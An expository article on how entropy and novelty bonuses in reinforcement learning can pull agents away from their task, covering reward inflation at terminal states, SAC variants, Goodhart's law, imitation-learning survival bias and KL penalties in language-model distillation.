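# When entropy and exploration bonuses conflict with the task in reinforcement learning

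## Entropy bonuses, exploration bonuses and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that earn reward. This works only if the program tries enough different things, so designers often add a bonus for variety to the task reward. An entropy bonus rewards the program for choosing its actions at random, and a novelty bonus rewards it for reaching situations it has seldom met. Engineers use these bonuses to train simulated walkers, real robots and, more recently, language models, and they often help. But they also change the training objective. A program that maximises task reward plus bonus may do the task badly, or never finish it, because the bonus is worth more.

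### Agent, reward and a chain of five nodes

Researchers call the learning program an agent. At each time step t it observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a number r(sₜ, aₜ), the reward, after which the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks come in episodes: a run goes on until the agent reaches a terminal state, and earns nothing after that. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

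J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, use a small task with five nodes in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts at node 0 and moves left or right. Each step that ends on nodes 0 to 3 earns a reward of −0.05, while reaching node 4 earns 0 and ends the episode. Episodes also end after 50 steps. Before discounting, the direct route returns −0.15 and wandering until the time limit returns −2.5, so the best policy is always to go right. The agent's action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers from 0.8 upwards move it right. An agent that picks numbers uniformly at random therefore goes right one time in ten, and its chance of moving right four times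 in a row is one in ten thousand. Even in this small task, an untrained agent may wander for a long time before it reaches node 4.

### Measuring randomness

Policy entropy measures how spread out the agent's choice of action is in a given state. For a finite set of actions it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A uniform choice among four actions has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 nats. If one action has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero, the minimum for a finite set of actions.

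For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, the policy has a probability density, and an integral replaces the sum in the entropy formula. The result, called differential entropy, can be negative. A uniform distribution on [−1, 1] has a differential entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, while one on [−0.1, 0.1] has log 0.2, or about −1.61. A negative value means only that the density is mostly above 1 where the policy puts its probability. Differential entropy falls without limit as the range of actions narrows towards a single point.

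Differential entropy also depends on the units of the action. Suppose a robot arm moves by a distance drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 metres. The entropy of this distribution is −1.61 when distance is measured in metres and 3.00 in centimetres, although the arm moves in the same way. A differential entropy of −1 therefore corresponds to a definite amount of randomness only for a given action scale, and even the sign of an entropy bonus depends on that scale.

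### The maximum-entropy objective

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds entropy to the reward at every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in its usual form:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The entropy coefficient α, also known as the temperature, converts nats into units of reward. At α = 0 the ordinary objective returns.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, turned into an algorithm called soft Q-learning. Let Q(s, a) be the soft value of taking action a in state s: the immediate reward plus all discounted future rewards and entropy rewards. For finitely many actions, the soft value of the state is

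V(s) = α log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

and the optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α )

so each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α). With continuous actions an integral again replaces the sum. The two levels connect through Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. As α shrinks, the logarithm of the sum approaches the largest Q, and the policy settles on the best action.

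At node 3 of the chain, going right ends the episode with a return of 0, while going left and then straight back to the goal gives a return of about −0.10. With α = 0.2, and ignoring any entropy after this step, the formula gives "right" a probability of 0.62 and "left" 0.38. The soft value of node 3 is then 0.095, which is the expected task reward of −0.038 plus 0.2 times an entropy of 0.66. This value is positive even though no reward in the task is. At α = 0.02, the probability of going right rises to 0.993.

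Multiplying every reward by ten while keeping α at 0.2 would have the same effect on the policy as that tenfold cut in α. In ordinary reinforcement learning, scaling all rewards this way leaves the best policy unchanged. An entropy coefficient that works well on one task can therefore work badly on another that differs only in the scale of its rewards.

### Two places where entropy can enter

Many algorithms alternate between estimating how good each action is and shifting the policy towards the better ones. Both can include entropy. In maximum-entropy methods, the value of an action includes the policy's entropy in the states the action leads to. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) points out that the entropy of the current time step enters separately, when the algorithm updates the policy. Here, "entropy reward" means the version that includes entropy in both places, so that future randomness has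 value.

The more modest version is policy-step entropy regularisation, which Yu and colleagues call the "entropy cost". It uses entropy only in the policy update, and Q contains only task reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most common training algorithms, uses entropy only in this way, if at all. The update still discourages putting all probability on one action, but it gives no action extra credit for the entropy available in later states. The difference is large on the chain. With an entropy reward, the agent can keep collecting that reward by going left at node 3, but not by going right. This incentive to stay causes reward inflation. With policy-step regularisation, the agent gains no entropy reward by staying.

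Haarnoja and colleagues regard the full version of the entropy bonus as central to their approach because it maximises the entropy of whole trajectories, which step-by-step randomisation does not. The full version also affects the task more.

### How soft actor-critic sets the coefficient

Since the right α depends on the scale of the rewards, choosing it by hand is laborious. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard maximum-entropy algorithm, adjusts it during training. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, restate the problem as a constraint: maximise task return, subject to an average policy entropy of at least a target H̄. The coefficient then acts as the price of meeting the constraint, and SAC lowers the loss

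L(α) = α ( H(π) − H̄ )

by small gradient steps, with H(π) averaged over states. If the policy is more random than the target, α falls. If it is less random, α rises. Because the constraint applies to the average, the policy can be precise in some states and loose in others.

The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six action dimensions. SAC squashes every action into the interval from −1 to 1, where a target of −1 per dimension is about as random as a uniform choice over 18% of the range. The rule is a convention tied to this scale and doesn't account for how much precision a particular task demands.

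Without the entropy constraint, the policy's entropy would drift below the target once the agent had learned the task. When the agent observes the full state, some deterministic policy always maximises task return, so the SAC paper expects the constraint to bind, with a positive α holding the policy's entropy at the target. The paper's evaluations use the mean action instead of a random draw. This removes the sampling noise from measured performance, but the agent still learned its values and its mean under the entropy reward.

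### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus depends on the state the agent reaches, whatever the spread of its actions. The simplest kind counts visits. If N(s) is the number of earlier visits to state s, the agent receives

r′ = r + β / √(N(s) + 1)

with β as the weight. The first visit pays β, the fourth β/2 and the hundredth β/10. In large environments, where exact repeats are rare, designers estimate the count from a predictive model, or pay the agent for observations that the model predicts badly. A count bonus fades by itself as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings. An entropy reward with a fixed α never does.

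### Why designers add them

Exploration is the oldest reason for adding an entropy term. An agent that settles on one action too early stops collecting evidence about the others, and an entropy term delays this. According to the SAC paper, an agent trained with the maximum-entropy objective explores more widely while still giving up on clearly unpromising actions, and it gives equal probability to actions that look equally good.

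Entropy can also help when there is nothing left to discover. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) built a 5×5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. They computed the exact direction of improvement at every update, so sampling luck played no part. About 25% of random starting points still ended in an inferior policy. When they added an entropy reward and reduced it during training, none did. They explain that a valley of bad policies separates the two solutions in the plain objective, and that randomness fills it in.

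The benefit of more noise varied with the task. On two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker, policies trained with more noise ended with two to eight times the reward of policies trained with little. On HalfCheetah, the final results were similar. These figures are rough because each setting had only five runs, but the difference between such similar robots is a reason not to assume a general rule.

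*Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) likewise distinguishes two effects of exploration terms. They can smooth the objective and remove local optima, and they also change the gradient estimates that the algorithm follows. *Maximum Entropy RL and Policy Gradients* (Bolland, 2026) illustrates the smoothing with a car in a valley. At entropy weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the objective has a good peak and a worse one. At 0.5, the worse peak is gone, and the value marked at the good peak has dropped from 71.4 to 64.1. Bolland does not state whether these values include the entropy term, so the drop cannot be read as a loss of task return.

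The third reason is robustness. An agent that has practised with noisy actions has experienced more of the situations that a push or a change of surface might put it in. The SAC researchers trained a four-legged robot, Minitaur, for about two hours on flat ground, and it then walked on a slope, through wooden blocks and down steps. They credit entropy maximisation for this, but they did not test a robot trained without it on the same obstacles, so the demonstration does not establish the cause.

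These motives entered the field at different times. In 1991, Williams and Peng studied entropy in early policy-gradient methods as a way to keep policies from becoming deterministic too soon. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used maximum entropy to infer a reward from demonstrations, since many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Ziebart's 2010 thesis gave the principle its general form for sequential decisions. Mnih and colleagues made policy-step regularisation common in deep reinforcement learning in 2016. Soft Q-learning (2017) and SAC (2018) then included the entropy reward in value estimates for continuous control. In the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) extends this history to language models and stresses that entropy is "not universally beneficial", since the same term can support exploration in one setting and add useless noise in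 another.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar short version is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Exam marks, for instance, track knowledge fairly well until students have strong enough reasons to cheat.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small environments (grids, cliffs, trees and random transition tables), drew a random true reward for each, and mixed it with a second random reward in varying proportions to create proxies. Then they optimised each proxy increasingly strongly and recorded the true return, scaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Their main measure, the normalised drop height,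 is the highest true return reached during optimisation minus the true return at full optimisation. Across 30,400 data points, the drop was above zero in 19.3% of experiments.

Their explanation starts from a table of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. All achievable tables together form a solid with flat faces, and the return is a linear function of the table. Inside the solid, the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Optimization eventually reaches a face and has to turn along it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward, as may each later turn. The researchers derived a rule for stopping early, given a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward. The rule prevented every drop in true reward, but stopping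 early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Karwowski and colleagues varied optimisation pressure in two ways, one of which was to change α, with a larger entropy reward meaning weaker pressure on the proxy. If the task reward is wrong, a more random policy can limit the damage. Conflicts between bonus and task are different, because there the task reward is right and the bonus diverges from it. The 19.3% figure is also not an estimate of how often bonuses do harm. The proxies were blends of random rewards, and an entropy reward, unlike a fixed reward on states and actions, changes with the policy.

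Designers want useful exploration and robustness, but these are hard to measure during training, so they reward entropy and visit counts instead. These bonuses can discourage useful exploration even in a very simple setting. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At startup the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark, or play with a display of random digits and colours that carries no information. They prove that under a count bonus, over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every reward-maximising policy skips the inspection, because the display keeps producing the varied observations that the bonus rewards.

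*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy. Nobody knows this gap in advance for reward models learned from human ratings. But when an entropy reward is added to a correct task reward, the gap is exactly −αH at each step. Designers can therefore calculate beforehand, as they rarely can with Goodhart problems, whether the bonus is large enough to outweigh the task.

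### A price of exploring, or a lasting conflict

Some loss of task reward is a normal part of learning. An agent that tries a bad action to learn about it earns less reward at the time, but if the bonus then fades, the loss ends too. In the grid experiment of Ahmed and colleagues, for example, entropy got the policy across the valley and then declined, and no run kept an inferior solution.

A conflict persists when the best policy for the task plus the bonus differs from the best policy for the task alone. More training does not help, because the agent is converging to the wrong policy. For finite action sets, the loss in task return is bounded. The policy that is best with the bonus scores at least as high on the combined objective as the task's best policy, and entropy is never negative. The task return it gives up therefore cannot exceed its own discounted entropy bonus, which is at most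 α log|A| / (1 − γ) for |A| actions. On the chain with two actions, α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 13.9. Never reaching the goal gives a discounted penalty of only 5, so the bound rules nothing out. To guarantee a loss below 0.05, the penalty for a single step, α would have to stay under about 0.0007. With continuous actions, there is no such bound. A deterministic policy has an entropy of minus infinity, so any fixed α above zero excludes it however well it performs.

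SAC with automatic tuning falls between the two cases. Its α usually declines from a high starting value, which suggests a temporary conflict, but the entropy target stays in force throughout training. If the task tolerates the noise that this target requires, the remaining conflict may be negligible. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) report that SAC failed on control problems that require precise, low-entropy policies, which other algorithms learned. The early effects of a high α may also persist after it declines. Yu and colleagues argue that by the time the coefficient is small, the agent may have settled into a habit that the bonus once rewarded, and it then has little randomness left to escape it.

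## How an entropy reward changes the value of ending an episode

When an episode ends, the entropy rewards stop along with the task rewards. SAC builds this into the targets from which it learns its values. The documentation of ObjectRL, a code library for reinforcement learning, gives the target as

y = r + γ(1 − d) ( min Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) )

where d is 1 if the step ended the episode and 0 otherwise, and the minimum is over two separate value estimates. The term −α log π(a′|s′) equals the entropy reward αH on average. On the final step, the factor (1 − d) removes all future task reward and all future entropy reward, and only r remains.

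Suppose an agent can either end the episode now, for nothing, or carry on indefinitely with a task reward of r per step and a policy entropy of H. Carrying on is worth

(r + αH) + γ(r + αH) + γ²(r + αH) + … = (r + αH) / (1 − γ)

When ending an episode is worth 0, the best policy depends on the sign of r + αH, the reward per step plus the entropy bonus. If the sum is positive, the best policy delays the end for as long as possible, and if it is negative, the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can. The discount factor γ changes how much better one choice is than the other, but not which is better. If ending gives a reward G instead, continuing is better when (r + αH)/(1 − γ) is larger than G.

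Designers usually make the per-step reward r negative if the agent should finish quickly and positive if it should survive. An entropy reward adds to r and can reverse its sign. Yu and colleagues introduced the term "reward inflation" for this distortion, and they use it even when a negative entropy reward lowers the total.

### The chain with a fixed and a tuned coefficient

On the five-node chain, a uniformly random policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so at α = 0.2 its entropy reward is 0.14 per step. Subtracting the step penalty of 0.05 leaves about 0.09 per step. With γ = 0.99, never finishing has a value of about 8.9, while stepping from node 3 to the goal has a value of 0.

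The break-even point is αH = 0.05. A uniform policy reaches it at an α of about 0.07. At α = 0.2, a policy reaches it with an entropy of 0.25 nats, which is that of a uniform choice over 64% of the action range.

The agent can delay reaching the goal without actively avoiding it, because a uniform policy rarely moves right and takes 9,220 steps on average to get from node 0 to node 4. A policy that always moves right must keep its actions in the top tenth of the range, so its entropy is at most −1.61 and it incurs an entropy penalty of at least 0.32 on every step.

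Yu and colleagues trained SAC and two variants of it on the chain, each with nine random seeds. SACLite drops the entropy reward and keeps entropy regularisation only in the policy update. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average. All other settings were the same.

With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress. Its value estimates kept rising during training because of the entropy rewards. SACLite and SACZero learned to reach the goal, and their estimates stayed closer to the true task returns.

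When SAC tuned α itself, it eventually succeeded every time but needed more training than the other two. Its value estimates first rose too high, then fell to the right level. The preference for staying reverses only once αH falls below 0.05, and how long this takes depends on how fast α can change. The official SAC code starts α at 1.0 and uses a learning rate of 0.0003. If each update lowers the logarithm of α by that amount, α needs almost 9,000 updates to reach 0.07. A lower starting value shortens this time but also reduces early exploration. If the entropy target is high, αH may settle above 0.05, and the preference will never reverse.

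As a control, Yu and colleagues made node 4 an ordinary state where the agent can stay without penalty, so episodes had no natural end. In that setting, a constant bonus c on every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, which leaves their order unchanged and so should do no harm. All three algorithms learned to spend 47 of the 50 steps at node 4, the most possible. The harm in the original chain therefore came from the terminal state.

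The 50-step time limit is not a terminal state here, so when an episode runs out of time, the algorithm should still add the estimated value of what would have followed, including later entropy rewards. It should set future value to zero only when the task itself ends the episode.

The sign rule also holds for rewards that have nothing to do with entropy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies agents whose reward is learned from human preferences, and examines loops, which are stretches of behaviour that end in the state where they began. The optimal agent never terminates if the best loop has a positive total reward, because it can repeat that loop for ever, and it always terminates if even the best loop has a negative total. Across 1,080 runs, this rule was highly predictive of where performance went wrong. In the chain with an entropy reward,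 stepping left and then back is a loop with a positive total, because each step earns +0.09.

### When the entropy is negative

When differential entropy falls below zero, the entropy reward becomes a penalty. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.1 for every step it survives. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, surviving indefinitely has a return of 10. If the entropy coefficient α is 0.2 and the entropy is −1, the reward per step becomes 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The return from surviving indefinitely is then −10, so ending the episode immediately is better.

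This calculation assumes the entropy is fixed. An agent that can act more randomly without losing task reward would do that instead of ending the episode. The agent therefore has an incentive to end the episode only if something keeps its entropy low, such as a task that requires precise actions or earlier training that has already made the policy precise. SAC's usual entropy target also keeps entropy low. At α = 0.2, when a six-dimensional policy is at its target entropy of −6, the entropy term subtracts 1.2 from the reward at each step.

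Changing the units of the action can also change whether the agent should end the episode. In the same survival task, a uniform policy over −1 to 1 earns 0.1 + 0.14 = +0.24 per step. If an engineer expresses the same movements as numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, the entropy becomes −1.61 and each step earns 0.1 − 0.32 = −0.22, so quitting becomes better than surviving. On the chain, the same rescaling turns +0.09 into −0.37, which would make finishing attractive.

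The preference can also change within a single training run. If the agent draws its actions uniformly from part of the range, its net reward per step in the survival task is zero when that part covers 30% of the range, which gives an entropy of −0.5. An untrained agent, whose actions are nearly uniform over the full range, gains from every extra step. Once its actions narrow to less than 30% of the range, every extra step lowers its return, even though neither α nor the task has changed.

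The evidence for this case is thin. Yu and colleagues mention only in a footnote that an agent with negative entropy may end a task early even when the best behaviour is to stay alive, and they did not test this. No published experiment appears to show a negative entropy reward making an agent quit. One likely reason is that SAC tunes α automatically. By the time entropy has fallen below zero, α has usually fallen too, and the remaining penalty may be small compared with the reward for survival. Early quitting does occur in experiments with other per-step penalties, in imitation learning and in the training of language models.

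### The robot that did the splits

Yu and colleagues also tested the three algorithms on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. Walking to the far end of the course earns a total reward of 300, spread evenly over the distance. Falling ends the episode and gives a reward of −100. All three algorithms started with α = 1 and trained for five million steps.

At that starting value, the entropy reward is much larger than the task reward. The robot has four motors, so a uniformly random policy has an entropy of 2.8 nats. If the robot could stay upright while moving at random, it would collect 300 in entropy rewards in about 110 steps, and an episode can last 1,600 steps.

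Soon after one million steps, most SAC episodes began to run to the time limit. When Yu and colleagues examined the policy saved at two million steps, they found that the robot was doing the splits on the ground, where it could not fall, and making no progress along the course. The robot received positive entropy rewards in this posture until they decayed at about 1.2 million steps, as α dropped. At two million steps the entropy reward was already very small, but the robot was still in the splits, and SAC needed a long time to recover.

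The penalty for falling is another reason to sit still, but it applied to all three algorithms, and SACLite and SACZero still got past this phase quickly. This suggests that the entropy reward caused the delay. On the hardcore version of the course, which has pits, stairs and other obstacles, SACZero did worse than SACLite. Subtracting the average removes the general incentive to prolong an episode, but the agent still earns a positive bonus for every step it spends in a posture that allows more random action than average.

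### SACLite and SACZero on other tasks

Yu and colleagues then ran a larger comparison on simulated control tasks. In many of these tasks, episodes end only at the time limit, so reward inflation in the strict sense cannot occur.

| Tasks | Can the task itself end an episode? | SAC compared with SACLite | SACZero compared with SACLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch: four robot-arm tasks | No | Much worse on Push and PickAndPlace | Similar on Push, clearly worse on Slide and PickAndPlace |
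| Box2D: two walkers, a lunar lander, a racing car | Yes | Much worse on BipedalWalker | Worse on the hardcore walker |
| MuJoCo: four locomotion tasks | Yes, except HalfCheetah | Very close, no overall winner | Very close |
| DeepMind Control: eight tasks | No | Much worse on three, almost the same on five | No better than SAC |
| Safety Gym: six navigation tasks with a safety limit | No | Slower on the Goal and Button tasks, much worse on Push | Similar on average |

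An entropy reward does not always hurt performance. In the MuJoCo locomotion tasks Hopper, Ant and Walker2D, an episode ends when the robot falls into an unhealthy position, yet the three algorithms scored almost the same. The robots earn reward at every step for moving forward, and the entropy reward was probably too small by comparison to change the preferred episode length.

Lowering the starting α did not reliably help. Starting at 0.1 instead of 1 improved SAC on BipedalWalker and the lunar lander, but it hurt SACLite on the hardcore walker and SACZero on the racing car, where the extra early randomness had been useful. It also did not solve SAC's problem on Fetch's Push task. SACLite did well throughout with α = 1, which suggests that a large coefficient does less damage when it acts only in the policy update.

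Yu and colleagues recommend SACLite in most cases and SACZero when a designer needs an entropy reward, but they don't reject the maximum-entropy objective itself. They also report that SACLite kept the robustness that people often credit to the entropy reward.

### Two explanations for harm in tasks that never end

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step of an endless task doesn't change the best policy, so SAC's poor results on Fetch, DeepMind Control and Safety Gym need another explanation, and Yu and colleagues offer two.

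The first is that the constant changes during training. The average entropy reward shifts as SAC tunes α and the policy's entropy approaches its target, and the value estimates have to shift with it. The size of this effect depends on the discount factor, which was 0.98 in the Fetch experiments. If the average entropy reward falls by 0.1, the correct value of every state falls by 0.1/(1 − 0.98) = 5. The ranking of the states stays the same, but the network has to relearn all their values, and the policy meanwhile follows outdated estimates.

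The second explanation is that the entropy reward is larger in states where the agent can vary its actions than in states where it must act precisely, and this changes which behaviour is best. Subtracting an average from the reward does not remove these differences between states.

SACZero helps separate the two explanations because it cancels the moving average but keeps the differences between states. If it does as well as SACLite, the moving average is enough to explain the problem, but if it still lags, the differences between states must play a part. By this test, the moving average accounts for the trouble on Fetch's Push task and in Safety Gym, where the algorithm's values were already unstable because it was also adjusting the weight of the safety limit during training. On the three DeepMind Control tasks, subtracting the average brought no gain, which suggests that differences between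 states were responsible. Both seem to matter on Fetch's PickAndPlace, since SACLite beat SACZero and SACZero beat SAC.

These are inferences from final performance and learning speed. Yu and colleagues did not measure how far the value estimates lagged or how the entropy reward varied across states. Still, the comparison covers 26 tasks, and it indicates that reward inflation explains only part of the damage an entropy reward can do.

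### A shorter horizon for entropy

Designers can also keep the entropy reward and limit how far ahead the agent counts it. Choe and Kim (2024), in *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, give entropy a discount factor of its own, γ_H, and train a separate part of the network to predict future entropy. Carrying on indefinitely is then worth

r/(1 − γ) + αH/(1 − γ_H)

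On the chain with γ = 0.99, the task part is −0.05/0.01 = −5. If γ_H is also 0.99, the entropy part is 13.9, so wandering forever beats finishing at once by 8.9, as before. If γ_H is 0.9, the entropy part falls to 1.4 and the total is −3.6, so finishing at once is better. The total changes sign at a γ_H of about 0.972.

A shorter entropy horizon limits how long the agent can benefit from delaying, but it does not remove the incentive to delay. The next step still nets +0.09. With γ_H = 0.9, a detour of up to 30 steps followed by the goal is still worth more than going straight there.

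Choe and Kim tested the idea on an 8×8 grid where the shortest route to the goal takes 10 steps. They first added a plain entropy reward to PPO, with coefficients of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. The agent became almost deterministic at the lowest coefficient and wandered indefinitely at the highest. With separate estimation and a one-step method for learning future entropy, the agent came close to the best policy for keeping routes both short and random. Lowering γ_H also made the outcome less sensitive to the coefficient.

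Choe and Kim judge entropy rewards more favourably than Yu and colleagues do. In their experiments, which included 16 video-game environments and four simulated robots, PPO with a separately estimated entropy reward consistently beat PPO with policy-step regularisation. The two findings can both be right because the setups differed. Choe and Kim used finite action sets, for which entropy is never negative, and a method that lets them shorten the entropy horizon, while Yu and colleagues tested continuous actions with the same discount factor for reward and entropy.

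### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning encountered the same problem before it was named reward inflation. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent trains against a classifier called a discriminator, which estimates the probability D(s, a) that a step came from an expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, but designers can choose the formula. Two common choices are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. With either formula, the reward is zero after an episode ends.

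Setting the value after termination to zero makes ending an episode look worse than it should when all other rewards are positive, and better than it should when they are all negative. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A perfectly trained discriminator comparing the two gives D = 1/2 to the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 to the step to the goal, and D = 0 to the step back, which the expert never takes. With the positive formula, −log(1 − D), these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ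 = 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44, so the agent earns more by going back and repeating the first step before it reaches the goal.

In experiments, this bias helped or hurt depending on the task. On Hopper, where the task itself rewards survival, an agent trained with a discriminator that always output 0.5 received a constant 0.69 per step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained by directly copying the expert's actions. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

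A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so nearly all rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents trained on log D failed to learn tasks in which an episode could end in several ways. These are the closest experimental parallels to an entropy penalty that makes an agent quit, although the penalty here comes from a discriminator.

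*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* fixes this by no longer treating the end of an episode as worth zero. Each finished episode moves into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state as for any other. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, the absorbing state looks like expert behaviour and earns a good reward. With this change, the robot arm learned from human demonstrations.

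SACZero follows similar logic. Paying the average entropy reward m at every step in the absorbing state, forever, would change the best policy in the same way as subtracting m from the reward at every step before the episode ends. This is because the value of every state differs between the two versions by the same constant, m/(1 − γ).

Absorbing states have practical drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that they make a task that ends into an endless one, and that engineers have to modify each environment to include them. The 2020 work on neutral rewards also found that an on-policy version of the method needed more data than the original algorithm.

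### Agents with entropy as their only reward

Some researchers want an agent to avoid endings. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to keep as many future paths open as possible. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent receives no task reward at all. It maximises

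E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The first term is the policy entropy, and the second is the randomness of the next state, given the current state and action. Both stay at zero once the agent enters a terminal state, so the agent avoids terminal states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this result as a built-in survival instinct. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot observe everything, and again sets the value of every terminal state to zero.

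In one experiment, a cart balanced a pole, and the episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit a border. An agent that earned 1 for every step it survived held the pole almost upright. The entropy-seeking agent also kept the pole from falling, but swung it widely from side to side. In another experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used SAC to train a simulated four-legged robot with every task reward set to zero. An episode ended when the robot fell or its body rose too high. The robot learned to stabilise itself and walk around, and it sometimes jumped or spun.

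Here r is zero, so the reward at each step is αH, which is never negative for a finite set of actions. With continuous actions, the incentive to keep the episode going depends on the action scale. If the allowed range were so narrow that even a uniform policy had negative entropy, the same objective would favour falling over at once.

The incentive can also make an agent safer. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, note that when failure ends the episode, losing the later entropy reward adds to the penalty for failing. With four actions, α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this added penalty can be as large as 0.2 × ln 4/(1 − 0.99), or about 28. They also found that, even where failures do not end the episode, agents under a safety constraint kept away from states with few safe actions. In their grid with a cliff, a higher α moved the most likely path further from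 the edge, and the agent took longer to reach its target. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the designer cares about the delay.

### A KL penalty can only be a charge

Many training methods keep a policy close to a reference policy π₀ by charging for the difference, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) )

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so a penalty on it can never add reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that if π₀ is uniform over the available actions, −KL equals H − log|A|, so subtracting log|A| from the entropy bonus turns it into a KL penalty. Within any one state, this penalty ranks policies exactly as entropy does, but it is never positive.

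The constant difference between an entropy reward and the matching KL penalty matters once an episode can end. Suppose an agent has four actions, α = 0.2, a policy entropy of 0.5 and a task reward of +0.1 per step. The entropy reward raises its net reward to +0.20 per step. The KL penalty lowers it to about −0.08, so the agent does better by ending the episode.

A language model, for example, writes text in small units called tokens and finishes the episode by choosing a special end token. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) rewarded each token by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. On average, this reward is minus the KL divergence between the two models. They found that summing it over the rest of the response favoured short sentences, and that the student began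 to produce empty responses.

Suppose the student incurs an average penalty of 0.1 nats per token because it cannot match the teacher exactly. A response of 100 tokens then has a total penalty of 10 nats. If the student instead stops immediately, with probability 0.5 where the teacher would stop with probability 0.001, the penalty for the end token is log(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2 nats, and no later tokens add to it. Stopping immediately therefore gives a smaller penalty, even though the teacher almost never does it. A student that could copy the teacher perfectly would have no penalty at any length, so it would have no such incentive to stop.

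Gu and colleagues corrected the bias by dividing the sum of future rewards by the number of tokens left, so that a response is no longer penalized more merely for being long. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) explains the same correction in terms of the coefficient. With a fixed weight β, summing the penalty makes its effective strength β times the response length, while averaging keeps it at β. In *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine each token's immediate reward with the average of the later rewards, and report that this discourages both overly short and overly long responses.

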